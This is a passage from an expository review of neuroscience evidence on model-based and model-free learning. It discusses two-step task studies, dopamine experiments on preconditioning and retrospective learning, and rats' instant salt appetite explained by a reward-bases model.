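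A prediction error in the striatum at the end of the trial doesn't show that the striatum is the model-free part of the system, because both learners have the same error at that point. In the worked example, the model-based learner raised the value of the violet stage from 0.5 to 0.75 using an error of 1 − 0.5, just as a model-free learner would. Miranda and colleagues acknowledge this overlap. The learners differ in how they get from the value of a stage to the value of a first choice.

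The sample is also limited, since one of the two monkeys supplied 508 of the 661 neurons and both had trained for a long time before the recordings began. In reply to a reviewer, Miranda and colleagues say that the balance between the two strategies stayed stable over weeks of testing. That makes a late shift in strategy unlikely, but it doesn't show what the monkeys had learned before testing started.

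### How to look like a planner without planning

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed that long training could teach an animal to imitate planning. They simulated a simpler version of the task with one option at each second stage. Each first choice led to its usual second stage 80% of the time. One second stage paid off 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swapped every 50 trials.

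One simulated learner used the last outcome as a cue. For each of four outcomes (a win at brown, a win at violet, no win at brown and no win at violet), it learned by ordinary model-free methods whether A or B tended to be rewarded on the next trial. After enough swaps, it had learned to choose B after a win at violet. A planner makes the same choice, but this learner doesn't represent the fact that B leads to violet. It has only learned that B tends to be rewarded after a win there.

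Another learner inferred a latent state, which was the stage that was currently better, and had a fixed first choice for each state. Its choices change more gradually than those of the learner that uses only the last outcome, which would switch after a single win. If the latent-state learner puts the probability that brown is better at 80%, one win at violet lowers it to 50%, and a second lowers it to 20% (ignoring the small chance of a swap in between). A planner's choices also reflect several past trials, so the latent-state learner imitates a planner better. It also earned about as much as the planner.

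Akam and colleagues could tell the planner and the latent-state learner apart by fitting models to their choices, but they had 100,000 simulated trials from each. Real data sets are smaller, and real animals may use several strategies at once.

The neural evidence from monkeys has the same weakness. One of Miranda and colleagues' main signs of planning is a signal that combines the previous trial's first choice, transition and outcome. The first choice and transition together determine which stage the monkey reached, so the signal amounts to "a good outcome at violet" or "a good outcome at brown". A planner needs this information, but the simplest imitator also uses it as its cue. The cue would have worked well for the monkeys because a good picture usually stayed good for several more trials. Miranda and colleagues say further work should check whether their signals come from planning or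 from predictions about hidden states that a model-free learner could use.

#### Does planning pay?

An animal has little reason to plan if planning brings no extra reward. In Akam and colleagues' simulations of the original human task, a planner won on 55.7% of trials and a simple model-free learner on 55.8%, only slightly more than the 50% expected from choosing at random throughout. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also reports that planning brings no extra reward in this task. The transitions and rewards involve so much chance that a good first choice hardly matters.

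Miranda and colleagues' version rewards planning slightly more. If the three outcomes count as 0, 1 and 2, simulated planners earned 1.30 units per trial, model-free learners 1.24, and random choosers 1.00. A monkey without a model could therefore have gained about four-fifths of a planner's advantage over random choice.

Making the task less random gives planners a clearer advantage. In Akam and colleagues' simpler version, planners won on 64.9% of trials and the model-free learner on 59.4%. But reducing the randomness also makes the location of the last win a better cue, so imitating planning becomes easier to learn.

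The simpler version can also mislead the analysis, because even the ordinary model-free learner appeared to reverse its response after rare transitions. This happens because the learner is usually already more likely to repeat a first choice when it is correct, and correct choices more often lead to a win after a common transition or no win after a rare one. Adding a term for whether the choice was correct removed the false sign of planning. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, likewise found that fairly small design changes can make purely model-free learners look model-based.

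The people in Daw and colleagues' study were probably not imitators, because they did only about 200 trials and the researchers had told them how the stages worked. Imitation is a greater concern with laboratory animals, which often do thousands of trials before anyone records their neural activity.

### How to look model-free while planning

Human studies have the opposite problem. Feher da Silva and Hare (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, found that people given fuller instructions made mostly model-based choices, with little or no sign of simple model-free learning. They had set out to study habits, as they explain in *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, but found effects of reward that neither kind of learning could explain. Suspecting that people had misunderstood the task, they replaced its abstract symbols and probabilities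 with a story in which one event physically caused the next, and the signs of model-free learning disappeared.

A planner with a wrong model can easily look partly model-free. Suppose the person in the worked example thinks that the transitions themselves keep changing, and takes the latest one very seriously. After A leads to violet, she raises her estimate of the chance that it will do so again from 0.3 to 0.86. Violet is now worth 0.75 to her and brown 0.5, so

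Q(A) = 0.14 × 0.5 + 0.86 × 0.75 = 0.715

while B is still worth 0.675. She chooses A again, as a model-free learner would, but she has planned her choice. Akam and colleagues simulated planners of this kind, and found that when they revised their beliefs about transitions quickly, winning by itself had a larger effect on their choices than its combination with the transition.

Poorer instructions can also remove the signs of planning. An experiment in *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values* used coloured shapes, and the colour of the first one determined what usually came next. The researchers told 21 people that their first choice would affect the second stage, but not that the effect depended on colour. The group's choices showed a clear model-free influence and no model-based one. The balance therefore depends heavily on what people think the task is, so the 39%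 in Daw and colleagues' study can't be a fixed property of the human brain.

Clear instructions don't remove every sign of model-free learning, however. In *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior*, Ben-Artzi, Pereg and colleagues (2026) had 504 people choose between coloured options that appeared on the left or right at random. They told everyone that only the colour mattered, gave about half of them a story to explain why, and let them start only after a perfect score on a quiz. Some trials offered two colours that had not been on the screen the time before, so the last outcome could not help people choose. They were still about 4% more likely to choose the same side again if it had just been rewarded. Another group kept learning about sides through three days of practice. The team also found this habit when it reanalysed data from 50 people who had done the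 two-step task with story instructions.

Planning doesn't explain this well, because a correct model of the task would give the side no value. Pure repetition doesn't either, because the effect depends on whether the last choice won. The effect is therefore some of the better evidence that people learn values without a model, though it fits poorly with Collins's finding that the slow process in her tasks ignored rewards. But the effect is small, and it doesn't show which part of the brain is responsible.

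### Interfering with the cortex and with dopamine

Recordings can't show whether an animal needs a signal to choose. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* (Akam, Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues, 2021) tested mice on a version of the task that makes it much harder for a fixed rule to imitate planning. The transitions sometimes swapped too, so that A, which had usually led to one stage, now usually led to the other. A fixed rule such as "choose B after a win at violet" then fails about as often as it works, while a planner only has to notice which way the transitions currently run.

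According to Miranda and colleagues' summary, silencing the anterior cingulate cortex impaired the mice's use of transitions but not their use of rewards. This is stronger evidence than the monkey recordings because it is causal and because simple rules that imitate model-based choice would do badly at the task. A mouse could still manage with a more elaborate rule covering four hidden situations, one for each combination of better stage and transition direction, but that rule would be much harder to learn.

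The result also narrows down what the anterior cingulate cortex contributes. To work out Q(B), a planner needs the chance that B leads to each stage, the value of each stage, and some way to combine them. The mice could still respond to rewards with the area silenced, so at least some of what they had learned from reward was probably still available. They lost the link between their actions and the stages that followed. The area may store that link and do the final calculation, or it may pass on a prediction such as "B leads to violet" for the striatum to evaluate. Silencing it would have much the same effect in both cases.

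Blanco-Pozo and colleagues interfered with dopamine instead. Their mice did a version of the task with fixed transitions, and the researchers could not tell from more than 180,000 trials which strategy the mice used. Neither a standard planner nor a standard latent-state learner matched the animals' choices, because the mice responded strongly to wins but treated a failure to win similarly whichever port it came from. When the researchers adjusted both models to allow for this, the models fitted about equally well.

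Dopamine recordings helped to distinguish inference from planning. As the previous section described, a win at one reward port lowered the dopamine response to the other port, which fits inference but not a planner that keeps a separate value for each port. The recordings don't rule out a planner that also represents the link between the two ports.

Extra dopamine at the outcome didn't affect the mice's next choice as a win would, although it made them begin the next trial sooner. This undermines a common reading of the task, in which any effect of reward on the next choice reflects either model-free learning from prediction errors or planning, because the mice may have been doing neither. Dopamine could still have helped them learn, over weeks of training, what to do in each inferred state.

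### Locating knowledge and locating value

The two-step task is better at locating knowledge of where actions lead than at locating the calculation of value. The mouse experiment gives good reason to think that the anterior cingulate cortex helps an animal use this knowledge. Signals that fit model-based value are much more widespread, appearing in all four areas that Miranda and colleagues recorded, including the putamen, and in the human ventral striatum. Model-free signals also appear in the prefrontal cortex. These findings don't fit well with the idea that the cortex plans and the basal ganglia form habits.

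These results don't show whether Byrnes's account or the original 2005 theory of two controllers is right. Byrnes expects the striatum to evaluate predictions from the cortex, so he would expect model-based values there. But in the 2005 theory, the planning circuit probably includes the dorsomedial striatum, so the caudate results are fairly easy to reconcile with that theory too. The results from the human ventral striatum are harder to reconcile with it, because it places a model-free critic there. Even so, the model-based part of that signal could come from cortical input that has no effect on what the striatum learns.

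The task also can't show whether the brain plans by rollouts. There is only one step between the first choice and the second stage, so a rollout that simulates each step is no different from a single thought such as "B will probably get me to violet". The successor representation, which stores the situations that usually follow each choice, also gives the same answer. For B it would contain 70% violet and 30% brown, the same numbers a planner uses. To separate these methods, an experimenter would need a longer chain of choices with a change somewhere in the middle.

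## Does dopamine teach only values, or the world model too?

The argument that the basal ganglia are model-free relies largely on the finding that dopamine neurons send the striatum a reward prediction error. This error can train cached values, but it can't teach an animal that a tone comes before a light when neither is related to food. That knowledge is part of a world model, and several experiments suggest that dopamine helps animals acquire it. If so, a dopamine signal in the striatum is much weaker evidence that the striatum learns without a model.

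### A tone, a light and some food

Psychologists use a procedure called sensory preconditioning to study learning without reward. First, a rat hears a tone and then sees a light several times, without getting food. Next, the light comes on without the tone, and food follows. Finally, the experimenter plays the tone alone. The rat looks for food, even though the tone has never been followed by food.

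A learner that only caches values wouldn't expect food at the tone. In the first stage every reward is zero, so δ is zero at both the tone and the light, and neither gains any value. In the second stage the light's value rises towards 1, but the tone is absent, so its value stays at zero. To expect food at the tone, the rat must have learned in the first stage that the light follows the tone, and combined that with what it later learned about the light.

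### Dopamine responses to inferred value

In *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors*, Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum (2016) recorded from 14 rats in a similar task with four sounds. The rats first heard sound A followed by B, and C followed by D. Next, B was followed by food and D by nothing. In the final test, the rats heard A and C without food, and spent more time at the food cup during A than during C. The team recorded 102 neurons in the ventral tegmental area during this test and classed 52 of them as dopamine neurons based on their firing patterns.

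These neurons fired more to A than to C. The average difference was about 0.7 times its standard deviation across neurons, slightly more than for B and D (0.6). Novelty doesn't explain this, because the team had treated A and C alike. The more strongly a neuron distinguished B from D, the more strongly it tended to distinguish A from C (correlation 0.63), so the same cells seem to respond to both experienced and inferred value. Daw had helped develop the two-controller theory, but in *The expanding role of dopamine* (Doll and Daw, 2016), he and Doll accepted that dopamine neurons play a more sophisticated role in predicting reward than researchers had thought.

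Temporal-difference learning can account for the result if it uses inferred states. Starkweather and Uchida, in *Dopamine signals as temporal difference errors*, describe evidence that dopamine neurons compute errors over "belief states" when an animal is unsure of its situation. Belief states are probabilities for the situations the animal might be in. A small extension of this idea covers sound A. Suppose A makes the cortex expect B with a probability of 0.8, and B is worth 1. If the critic receives this expectation, it values A at 0.8 straight away, and δ at the start of A is about 0.8. The critic still only looks up learned values, as in Blanco-Pozo and colleagues' explanation of their mice. This fits the recordings well but doesn't explain how the rat learned the link between A and B.

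Alternatively, the rat may not infer anything. When B comes before food, it may remind the rat of A, and A may then gain value as though it had been there too. Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum (2017), in *Preconditioned cues have no value*, tested this by seeing which cues rats would work for, a common measure of a cue's own value. The rats worked for a cue that had come before food, and for a second-order cue, which had come before a cue that already predicted food. They didn't work for a preconditioned cue like A, so A probably had no cached value.

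This makes the dopamine response to A puzzling. If A triggers a burst of dopamine, and bursts reinforce whatever the rat has just done, rats should learn to press a lever that plays A. Perhaps the burst is too small, or fades too quickly when no food arrives.

### Turning dopamine neurons on and off

In another experiment in 2017, Sharpe's group tested whether dopamine helps rats learn the link between two neutral cues. The rats' dopamine neurons contained a light-sensitive protein, so the team could make the neurons fire by shining light into the ventral tegmental area. The rats first learned that cue A came before cue X. The next day, A sometimes appeared with a new cue, C or D, and X still followed. Since A already predicted X, the rats should have learned little about the link between C or D and X. This is the blocking effect again, with a neutral cue in place of food.

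If M(C→X) is how strongly C predicts X, a simple learning rule would be

M(C→X) ← M(C→X) + α[1 − M(A→X) − M(C→X)]

The term in square brackets is the error in predicting X. With M(A→X) = 1 and M(C→X) = 0, the error is zero and the rat learns nothing about C. But if a burst of dopamine adds 0.5 to the error and α = 0.5, then M(C→X) rises to 0.25.

On eight trials with C, the team used light to trigger a dopamine burst as X began. On eight trials with D, they delivered the same light two or three minutes after X had ended. Then, for four days, sucrose pellets followed X. In the final test, the 18 rats with the light-sensitive protein looked for food more often during C than during D, while the 19 rats without it treated C and D alike.

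A cached value could also have drawn the rats to the food cup, so the team tried outcome devaluation. Five rats ate sucrose just before a drug made them ill, and five others ate it about six hours after the drug. The first group then visited the cup less than the second when they heard C. The difference was about 1.6 standard deviations, although that estimate is very rough with so few rats. The result suggests that C made the rats expect sucrose in particular, and a cached value can't produce such a specific expectation.

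The group also tried the reverse, silencing dopamine neurons for 2.5 seconds during the switch from one neutral cue to the next. The 17 rats that received this treatment later responded less to the first cue than to a similar cue from a pair they had learned with dopamine intact. The 24 control rats responded equally to both.

#### Does the burst add value as well?

Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020), in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, repeated the experiment with C and D in 16 rats, and also let the rats press levers to hear the cues. Extra dopamine again made the rats look for food when they heard C, but they pressed no more for C than for D. They did press for X, which had come before food.

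Eight bursts might be too few to add much value, so the team ran two more experiments. The first relied on the finding that, in sensory preconditioning, rats respond to A after 12 pairings with B but not after 48, perhaps because they come to treat "B after A" as different from B alone. If a burst adds value to A, it should make rats respond to A more, but if it speeds up learning about the pair, it might act like extra pairings and make them respond less. After 12 pairings, 14 control rats went to the food cup more at A than at C, but 14 rats that had received a burst with each B did not.

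In the last experiment, one sound led to food only when it followed a light, and another only when it didn't. The team triggered dopamine at the start of either sound whenever it followed the light, for a total of 280 times. Six stimulated rats learned to tell the trials apart faster than six controls, but they didn't press a lever for the light any more than the controls did. If the dopamine had only made the light more valuable, it should have made the task harder, because the light came before food on some trials and nothing on others.

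The statistical evidence is weaker than the number of experiments suggests. In the four preconditioning experiments, two from 2017 and two from 2020, chance alone would produce a group difference at least as large as the one observed between 3.7% and 4.9% of the time, just under the usual 5% limit. The tests that found no added value also used small groups. Dopamine can certainly make things worth working for, since the same rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own dopamine neurons. Sharpe and colleagues also mention that a cue can gain value if researchers pair it with dopamine many times and nothing else happens. The experiments therefore show that a burst can do something other than add value, but not that it never adds value.

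A dopamine burst could teach a rat that X follows C even though the burst doesn't identify X. The three-factor rule described earlier strengthens a connection only if the neurons on both sides of it have been active. If a similar rule applied to neurons that represent C and X, the active neurons would determine what the rat learned, and dopamine would control how much it learned. The learning could have taken place in the cortex rather than the striatum, because the stimulated dopamine neurons project to many regions.

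### Prediction errors for neutral sounds

In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) measured dopamine in the striatum. Fourteen rats heard sound A followed by sound B, and C followed by D, 12 times each, without food. Dopamine rose at every sound, but less as the sounds became familiar. The rise shrank faster and further for B and D, which the rats could predict, than for A and C. This happened in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the ventral striatum, and more slowly in the dorsomedial striatum. When the team later paired B with food, dopamine in both places behaved like a reward prediction error, although the effect was weaker in the dorsomedial striatum.

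Part of this might still be a reward error if unfamiliar sounds are slightly rewarding. Suppose each sound brings a novelty bonus of 1. Once the rat has learned that another sound follows A, A predicts that sound's bonus, so δ is 1 − 1 = 0 when B arrives. Costa and colleagues reply that the response to A should then have grown, as the response to B did when B came to predict food. But the bonus may have shrunk as the sounds became familiar, so this reply isn't conclusive.

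Two smaller experiments help separate the explanations. In one, with five rats, the team reversed the order of each pair after training, so that B came before A. In the other, with six rats, the team swapped the second sounds, so that D followed A and B followed C. The table shows what a learner should do if it predicts only the size of the bonus, and what it should do if it predicts which sound comes next.

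| Test | Predicts only the bonus | Predicts the sound | Dopamine |
|---|---|---|---|
| B follows A, as in training | Small response to B | Small response to B | Small |
| B comes first | Large response to B | Large response to B | Large |
| D follows A instead of B | Small response to D | Large response to D | Larger than before the swap |

Only the swap distinguishes the two. D is as familiar as B, so it should bring the same bonus, and a learner that predicted only value would have no error. The rise in dopamine after the swap is therefore the best evidence that the striatum receives errors about which event occurred. But this evidence is fragile. The response built up between one and three seconds after the sound began, whereas the others peaked within a second, so the team measured it over a different period. The team also had only three swapped trials of each pair.

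In the final test, the rats' dopamine responses didn't quite match the earlier recordings from dopamine neurons. The six control rats looked for food more when they heard A than when they heard C, but their dopamine responses to the two sounds were about the same. In eight other rats, silencing the lateral orbitofrontal cortex before the test lowered the response to A in the nucleus accumbens without significantly changing the responses to the other sounds. Part of the response to A therefore seems to depend on what the cortex has learned about the sounds, though you couldn't tell this from the size of the response alone.

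The team also recorded from the dorsolateral striatum, which rats need to form habits. Dopamine there seemed to track the animals' movements more than the sounds, so they didn't analyse it further.

### Learning which cues matter

*Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* (Liebana, Laffere and colleagues, 2025) did find a clear teaching signal in the dorsolateral striatum. Mice earned water by turning a wheel to move a striped pattern from the left or right of a screen to the centre. Thirty of the 40 mice reached 70% correct, typically after 19 days. Some learned to respond to the pattern on both sides. Others attended to only one side, for example choosing right if they saw the pattern on the right and left if they didn't. This works just as well, because a pattern that isn't on the right must be on the left.

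Suppose such a mouse is right 80% of the time when the pattern is on the left. When the water arrives, a prediction error based on everything the mouse knows would be only 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. But the mouse hasn't learned to associate the left-hand pattern with anything, so an error based on the pattern alone would be 1 − 0 = 1. Dopamine resembled the second error, since it barely responded to patterns on the side the mouse ignored and rose strongly when water followed them.

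The team reproduced this with a deep network, which has more than one layer of adjustable connections. The first layer, which roughly represents the cortex, learns how much weight to give each input. The second layer represents connections from the cortex to the striatum, and turns those inputs into a value for choosing left and a value for choosing right. An error based on all the inputs trains the first layer. In the second layer, separate errors train the connections that carry the pattern and those that carry the unchanging background. The dopamine signal matched the pattern error. A network with only one adjustable layer didn't produce one-sided learners.

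The team also silenced dopamine release in the dorsolateral striatum of five mice at random moments throughout training, and the mice's accuracy stayed near 50%. In five other trained mice that used the patterns on only one side, the team triggered extra dopamine release after wrong choices. Accuracy fell only for patterns on that side, whereas extra water after wrong choices affected every kind of trial. Wheel movements had little effect on the dopamine signal, so it doesn't look like the action prediction error that Greenstreet and colleagues found in the tail of the striatum.

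Liebana and colleagues' network learns which features of a situation matter, which a good world model must also do. But it doesn't learn which situations follow which, and it chooses by comparing two stored values. It is therefore a model-free learner that builds its own states. The recordings don't show what trains the first layer, because the measured dopamine matched only one of the errors in the second layer. These results are some of the better evidence for model-free learning in the dorsolateral striatum.

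### Does the burst at a cue act as an error?

In temporal-difference learning, the dopamine burst at a cue that predicts food is an error signal, and it can drive learning about whatever came before the cue. Suppose a rat has learned that cue A predicts food, and now hears a new cue, C, just before A. When A begins, δ = V(A) − V(C) = 1 − 0 = 1 (with γ = 1), so C gains value even if no food comes. *Higher-Order Conditioning and Dopamine* describes an experiment in which Maes and colleagues silenced dopamine neurons as the first cue ended and the second began. The rats later responded less to the first cue, as the theory predicts.

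Silencing the neurons might instead have removed the rats' expectation of food, which would also have kept C from gaining value. To check, Maes's team presented A together with a new cue, silenced dopamine again as A began, and then gave the rats food. If the rats had lost their expectation, the food would have surprised them and they would have learned about the new cue. But they learned no more about it than about a control cue, for which the team silenced dopamine between trials instead. The burst therefore seems to drive learning, and isn't needed for the rat to keep expecting food.

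This supports the temporal part of the theory, in which errors move back from the food to earlier cues. It doesn't show that the rat learns a value, because a burst at A could just as well strengthen the knowledge that A follows C.

### Learning backwards from a reward

A more radical proposal replaces the reward prediction error. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (2022), Huijeong Jeong and colleagues argued that animals learn which events tend to come before a reward and use this to work out what to expect. They compared their theory with temporal-difference learning in eight tests and reported that every result fitted theirs.

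The two directions can give very different numbers. Suppose a cue appears 100 times and ten rewards arrive, each just after the cue. The chance that a reward follows the cue is only 10%, but the chance that the cue came before a reward is 100%. Bayes' rule turns the second number into the first:

P(reward follows cue) = P(cue came before reward) × P(reward) / P(cue) = 1 × 10/100 = 0.1

If the rewards stop, the probability of reward falls to zero, and the animal stops expecting one. But every reward it has received followed the cue, so its backward memory (the share of rewards that followed the cue) is intact, and it can relearn quickly when rewards return. If ten extra rewards arrive without the cue, only half of all rewards have followed it, and the backward memory weakens.

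Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues tested this prediction in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026). Mice learned that two tones, A and B, each led to sucrose half the time. One group then heard A repeatedly without sucrose, until they stopped licking in anticipation. A second group went through the same trials with A, mixed with trials in which B still led to sucrose. The team later stopped the sucrose after B too, then restored it for both tones. The first group started licking at A again within a few trials. The second group relearned about as slowly as it had first learned, and 40% of its mice never relearned. When the team silenced dopamine neurons as the sucrose arrived after B, the mice kept their memory of A.

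A defender of reward prediction errors could say that the mice had inferred a latent state, such as "A no longer brings reward", and had stored the old memory under a different state. The team therefore waited until another group of mice had stopped responding to A, and gave them the rewarded trials with B only in later sessions. By then, the old memory should have been stored separately, so the trials with B should not have affected it. These mice still relearned A slowly, which counts strongly against the latent-state models that the team considered.

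Other evidence favours temporal-difference learning. Qian and colleagues (2025) gave mice extra rewards while a cue still predicted its usual reward. Uncued extra rewards reduced both licking and dopamine responses to the cue, but extra rewards with their own cue didn't. They concluded that this conflicts with the causal theory and fits temporal-difference models, provided the models represent the time between trials suitably. In Jeong's experiment, rewards that followed another cue did weaken the old memory. The two results may be compatible, because Qian and colleagues measured responses to a cue that still predicted reward, while Jeong and colleagues measured how fast mice relearned a cue that had stopped predicting it.

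Dopamine sometimes also ramps up as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, which is hard to explain as a prediction error. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* reports that this happens only when the gaps between trials are short compared with the trials themselves. But Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, point out that a temporal-difference error can also produce a ramp if value rises steeply enough near the goal, so the ramps don't settle the dispute either.

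### Can the striatum still be model-free?

Dudhabhate and Costa think the reward-error theory can explain many findings that seem to conflict with it, including dopamine responses when one reward replaces another of the same size. Different dopamine neurons could track separate values for different kinds of reward. But they don't think the theory can explain dopamine's role in learning without reward. Costa also worked on the study of neutral sounds, whose strength as evidence depends a good deal on the small swap experiment.

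Even if dopamine carries a reward prediction error, the basal ganglia aren't necessarily model-free, because the expectation behind the error can come from a world model. Sadacca and colleagues' recordings suggest that it sometimes does. In that case the striatum could still store ordinary learned values while the cortex supplies predictions for the striatum to evaluate, as in the whole-system view.

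A second gap is that dopamine may teach different things in different parts of the brain. The dorsolateral striatum still looks like the best candidate for model-free learning, because Liebana and colleagues found reward errors in it and nobody has reported errors for neutral cues there. The nucleus accumbens has the clearest reward errors, but the case for it is weaker because Costa and colleagues also found errors for neutral sounds there.

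Learning about neutral cues also poses some difficulty for the whole-system view. In both Byrnes's and Millidge's accounts, the cortex builds its world model by predicting sensory input, without needing dopamine. If rats need dopamine to learn that a light follows a tone, that part of both accounts needs changing. A useful experiment would block dopamine in the striatum alone, or in the orbitofrontal cortex alone, while rats learn about the tone and the light. If this learning requires dopamine only in the orbitofrontal cortex, the striatum could still be a model-free critic, and dopamine would be training the world model as well as the values.

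## How do animals act on a need they have never felt before?

Model-free learning relies on cached values, which change only with new experience. This looks like a serious weakness, because hunger and thirst come and go all day. But rats don't show this weakness consistently. In one experiment, they acted at once on a need they had never felt. In another, thirsty rats knew how to get sugar water but made no special effort to get it unless they had drunk it while thirsty before.

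### Rats that suddenly want salt

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained 12 rats with levers that slid out of the wall along with a sound. Pressing the levers did nothing. After one lever appeared, a tube squirted water three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. After another, the rat got a squirt of sugar solution, and after a third, it got nothing. The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

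One night, after at least 50 of these pairings, the team injected the rats with two drugs that mimic a severe lack of salt. The next day the levers appeared again, this time without any liquid. The first time the salt lever slid out, the rats went to it, sniffed it and nibbled it, and they pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever as before and ignored the third one, so the drugs hadn't made all levers more attractive. Several days later, when the rats' salt levels were back to normal, they were much less drawn to the salt lever, although they had not tasted the very salty water since the day of the test.

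If the salt lever had a cached value of −1, a model-free learner should have kept avoiding it, because nothing between training and the test could have corrected that value.

A learner could also store separate values for "salt lever, enough salt" and "salt lever, too little salt", but these rats had no experience from which to learn the second. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* explains that sodium deficiency suits this kind of experiment because laboratory animals almost never experience it. Byrnes notes that the rats might have learned from once being slightly short of salt while eating slightly salty food, but he doubts that this explains the result.

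### Rats that don't know what they want

In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Byrnes describes a contrasting experiment by the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and to pull a chain for food pellets. The psychologists then tested them when they were thirsty and no longer hungry, with the lever and chain disconnected. The rats pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain.

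Other rats had drunk sugar water while thirsty before they saw the lever. When these rats were thirsty again at the test, they pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain. Drinking sugar water beforehand while hungry made no difference. Psychologists call this incentive learning, because the rat learns from experience how good an outcome is in a particular bodily state.

All of these rats had been thirsty before and had drunk plain water. When researchers used a weaker sugar solution, rats favoured the lever without the extra experience. Dickinson and Balleine suggest that weak sugar water tastes much like ordinary water, so the rats already knew it was good when they were thirsty.

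### Does the salt result need a model?

Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, argue that the rats must have known which taste each lever predicted. A cached value of −1 could equally stand for salt, an electric shock or an illness, so a lack of salt would be no reason to change it.

This knowledge could be simple. A cue may come to activate some of the same sensory areas as the outcome it predicts, an idea that goes back to Pavlov. The lever would then evoke some of the salty taste, and the rat's need for salt would change how it reacts to both the lever and the taste, without the rat having to search a tree of possible futures.

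Knowing that salt is coming isn't enough, however. Every memory these rats had of intense salt was unpleasant, so a planner that looked up the value of salt in memory would get −1 too. Something other than memory has to supply the new value. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* offered a formula for this:

V(s) = r + log κ + γV(s′)

Here r is the learned value of what comes straight after the cue, and κ (kappa) depends on the body's state. During training, κ is 1 and log κ is 0. If a lack of salt raises κ to 7.4, log κ is about 2, and a lever with r = −1 becomes worth +1. But Dayan and Berridge say that this describes the change without explaining how the brain produces it. The increase in κ also has to apply only to salt, or the sugar lever would have become more attractive as well, so the brain still needs to know which taste goes with which lever.

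The experiment also adds to the evidence that dopamine neurons respond to more than cached values. In a separate group of rats, Robinson and Berridge measured a protein that builds up in neurons after activity. In the ventral tegmental area, it rose by more than 450% when salt-deprived rats saw the salt lever. According to Dayan and Berridge, salt deprivation alone had no significant effect there. The protein doesn't show how much dopamine the neurons released, but the finding suggests the dopamine system took part in the change.

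Dayan and Berridge suspect that rats judge cues and actions differently. Blocking dopamine makes a reward cue less attractive but leaves incentive learning intact. They also consider an explanation based on two competing controllers. A rat that sees a salt cue only has to predict the salt, while a rat at a lever must also judge whether pressing will work. The planner of the rat at the lever may therefore be less certain, which leaves the habit system in control.

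### A separate value for each kind of reward

Millidge disagrees that the rats needed a model. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, describe a model-free learner that passes the salt test. It treats reward as a weighted sum:

r = Σ wᵢrᵢ

Each rᵢ is the amount of one kind of reward, such as salt, water or food, and wᵢ is how much the animal currently wants it. The learner keeps a separate value, Vᵢ, for each kind, and trains it with a separate prediction error:

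δᵢ = rᵢ + γVᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)

When the learner needs an overall value, it adds these up using the current weights:

V = Σ wᵢVᵢ

In the salt experiment, suppose each squirt contains one unit of salt or one unit of sugar, and the weight for sugar is always +1. The weight for salt is −1 in normal rats and +1 in salt-deprived ones.

| Lever | Salt expected | Sugar expected | Value in normal rats | Value in salt-deprived rats |
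|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt | 1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Sugar | 0 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Third lever | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The salt lever becomes attractive without relearning, because the rat expects as much salt as before and only the weight has changed. The other two levers keep their values, as they did in the experiment. The weight could depend on the difference between the body's ideal and actual salt levels, so it would be positive when the rat has too little salt and negative when it has too much. If evolution built in this comparison, it would work the first time a rat ran short of salt. Evolution would also have to provide the separate value for salt, since the rat must have tracked salt before it had any use for it.

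The general idea that a cue's appeal depends on the body's current state is older, and *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces it to the psychologist Frederick Toates in the 1980s. Separate values could make the idea work over many steps. In a 2023 preprint of *Reward-Bases*, Millidge and colleagues point out that the formula with κ adjusts only the next reward, so it can't guide a rat to salt several steps away.

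Some other theories define reward as whatever brings the body closer to its ideal state. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies this idea to salt, and the idea explains why salt tastes good to a rat that needs it. But according to Millidge and colleagues, animals that learned this way would usually store a single overall value, so they would have to taste the salt before they approached the lever.

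### When the sum gives the wrong answer

The separate values add up correctly because the reward at every step is itself a weighted sum. If E stands for the average over everything that might happen next, then

V = E[Σ wᵢrᵢ + γ Σ wᵢrᵢ′ + …] = Σ wᵢ E[rᵢ + γrᵢ′ + …] = Σ wᵢVᵢ

This works only if every value averages over the same possible futures, which requires the animal's policy (its rule for choosing actions) to stay fixed. But an animal whose needs have changed will usually want to behave differently.

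Suppose a corridor ends in a fork, with water on the left and food on the right, and a rat can visit only one side per trip. It learns about the corridor while thirsty and always turns left. With γ = 1, the corridor's value for water is 1 and its value for food is 0. When the rat is later hungry but not thirsty, the weighted sum for the corridor is 0, although the rat could get food by turning right. The salt experiment avoided this problem because the salt arrived whatever the rat did.

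A learner could instead work out each value as though it were always going to pursue that reward. The corridor would then be worth 1 for water and 1 for food. A rat that wanted both equally would expect a total of 2, but it can only get 1. The general rule, for weights that aren't negative, is

max Σ wᵢQᵢ ≤ Σ wᵢ max Qᵢ

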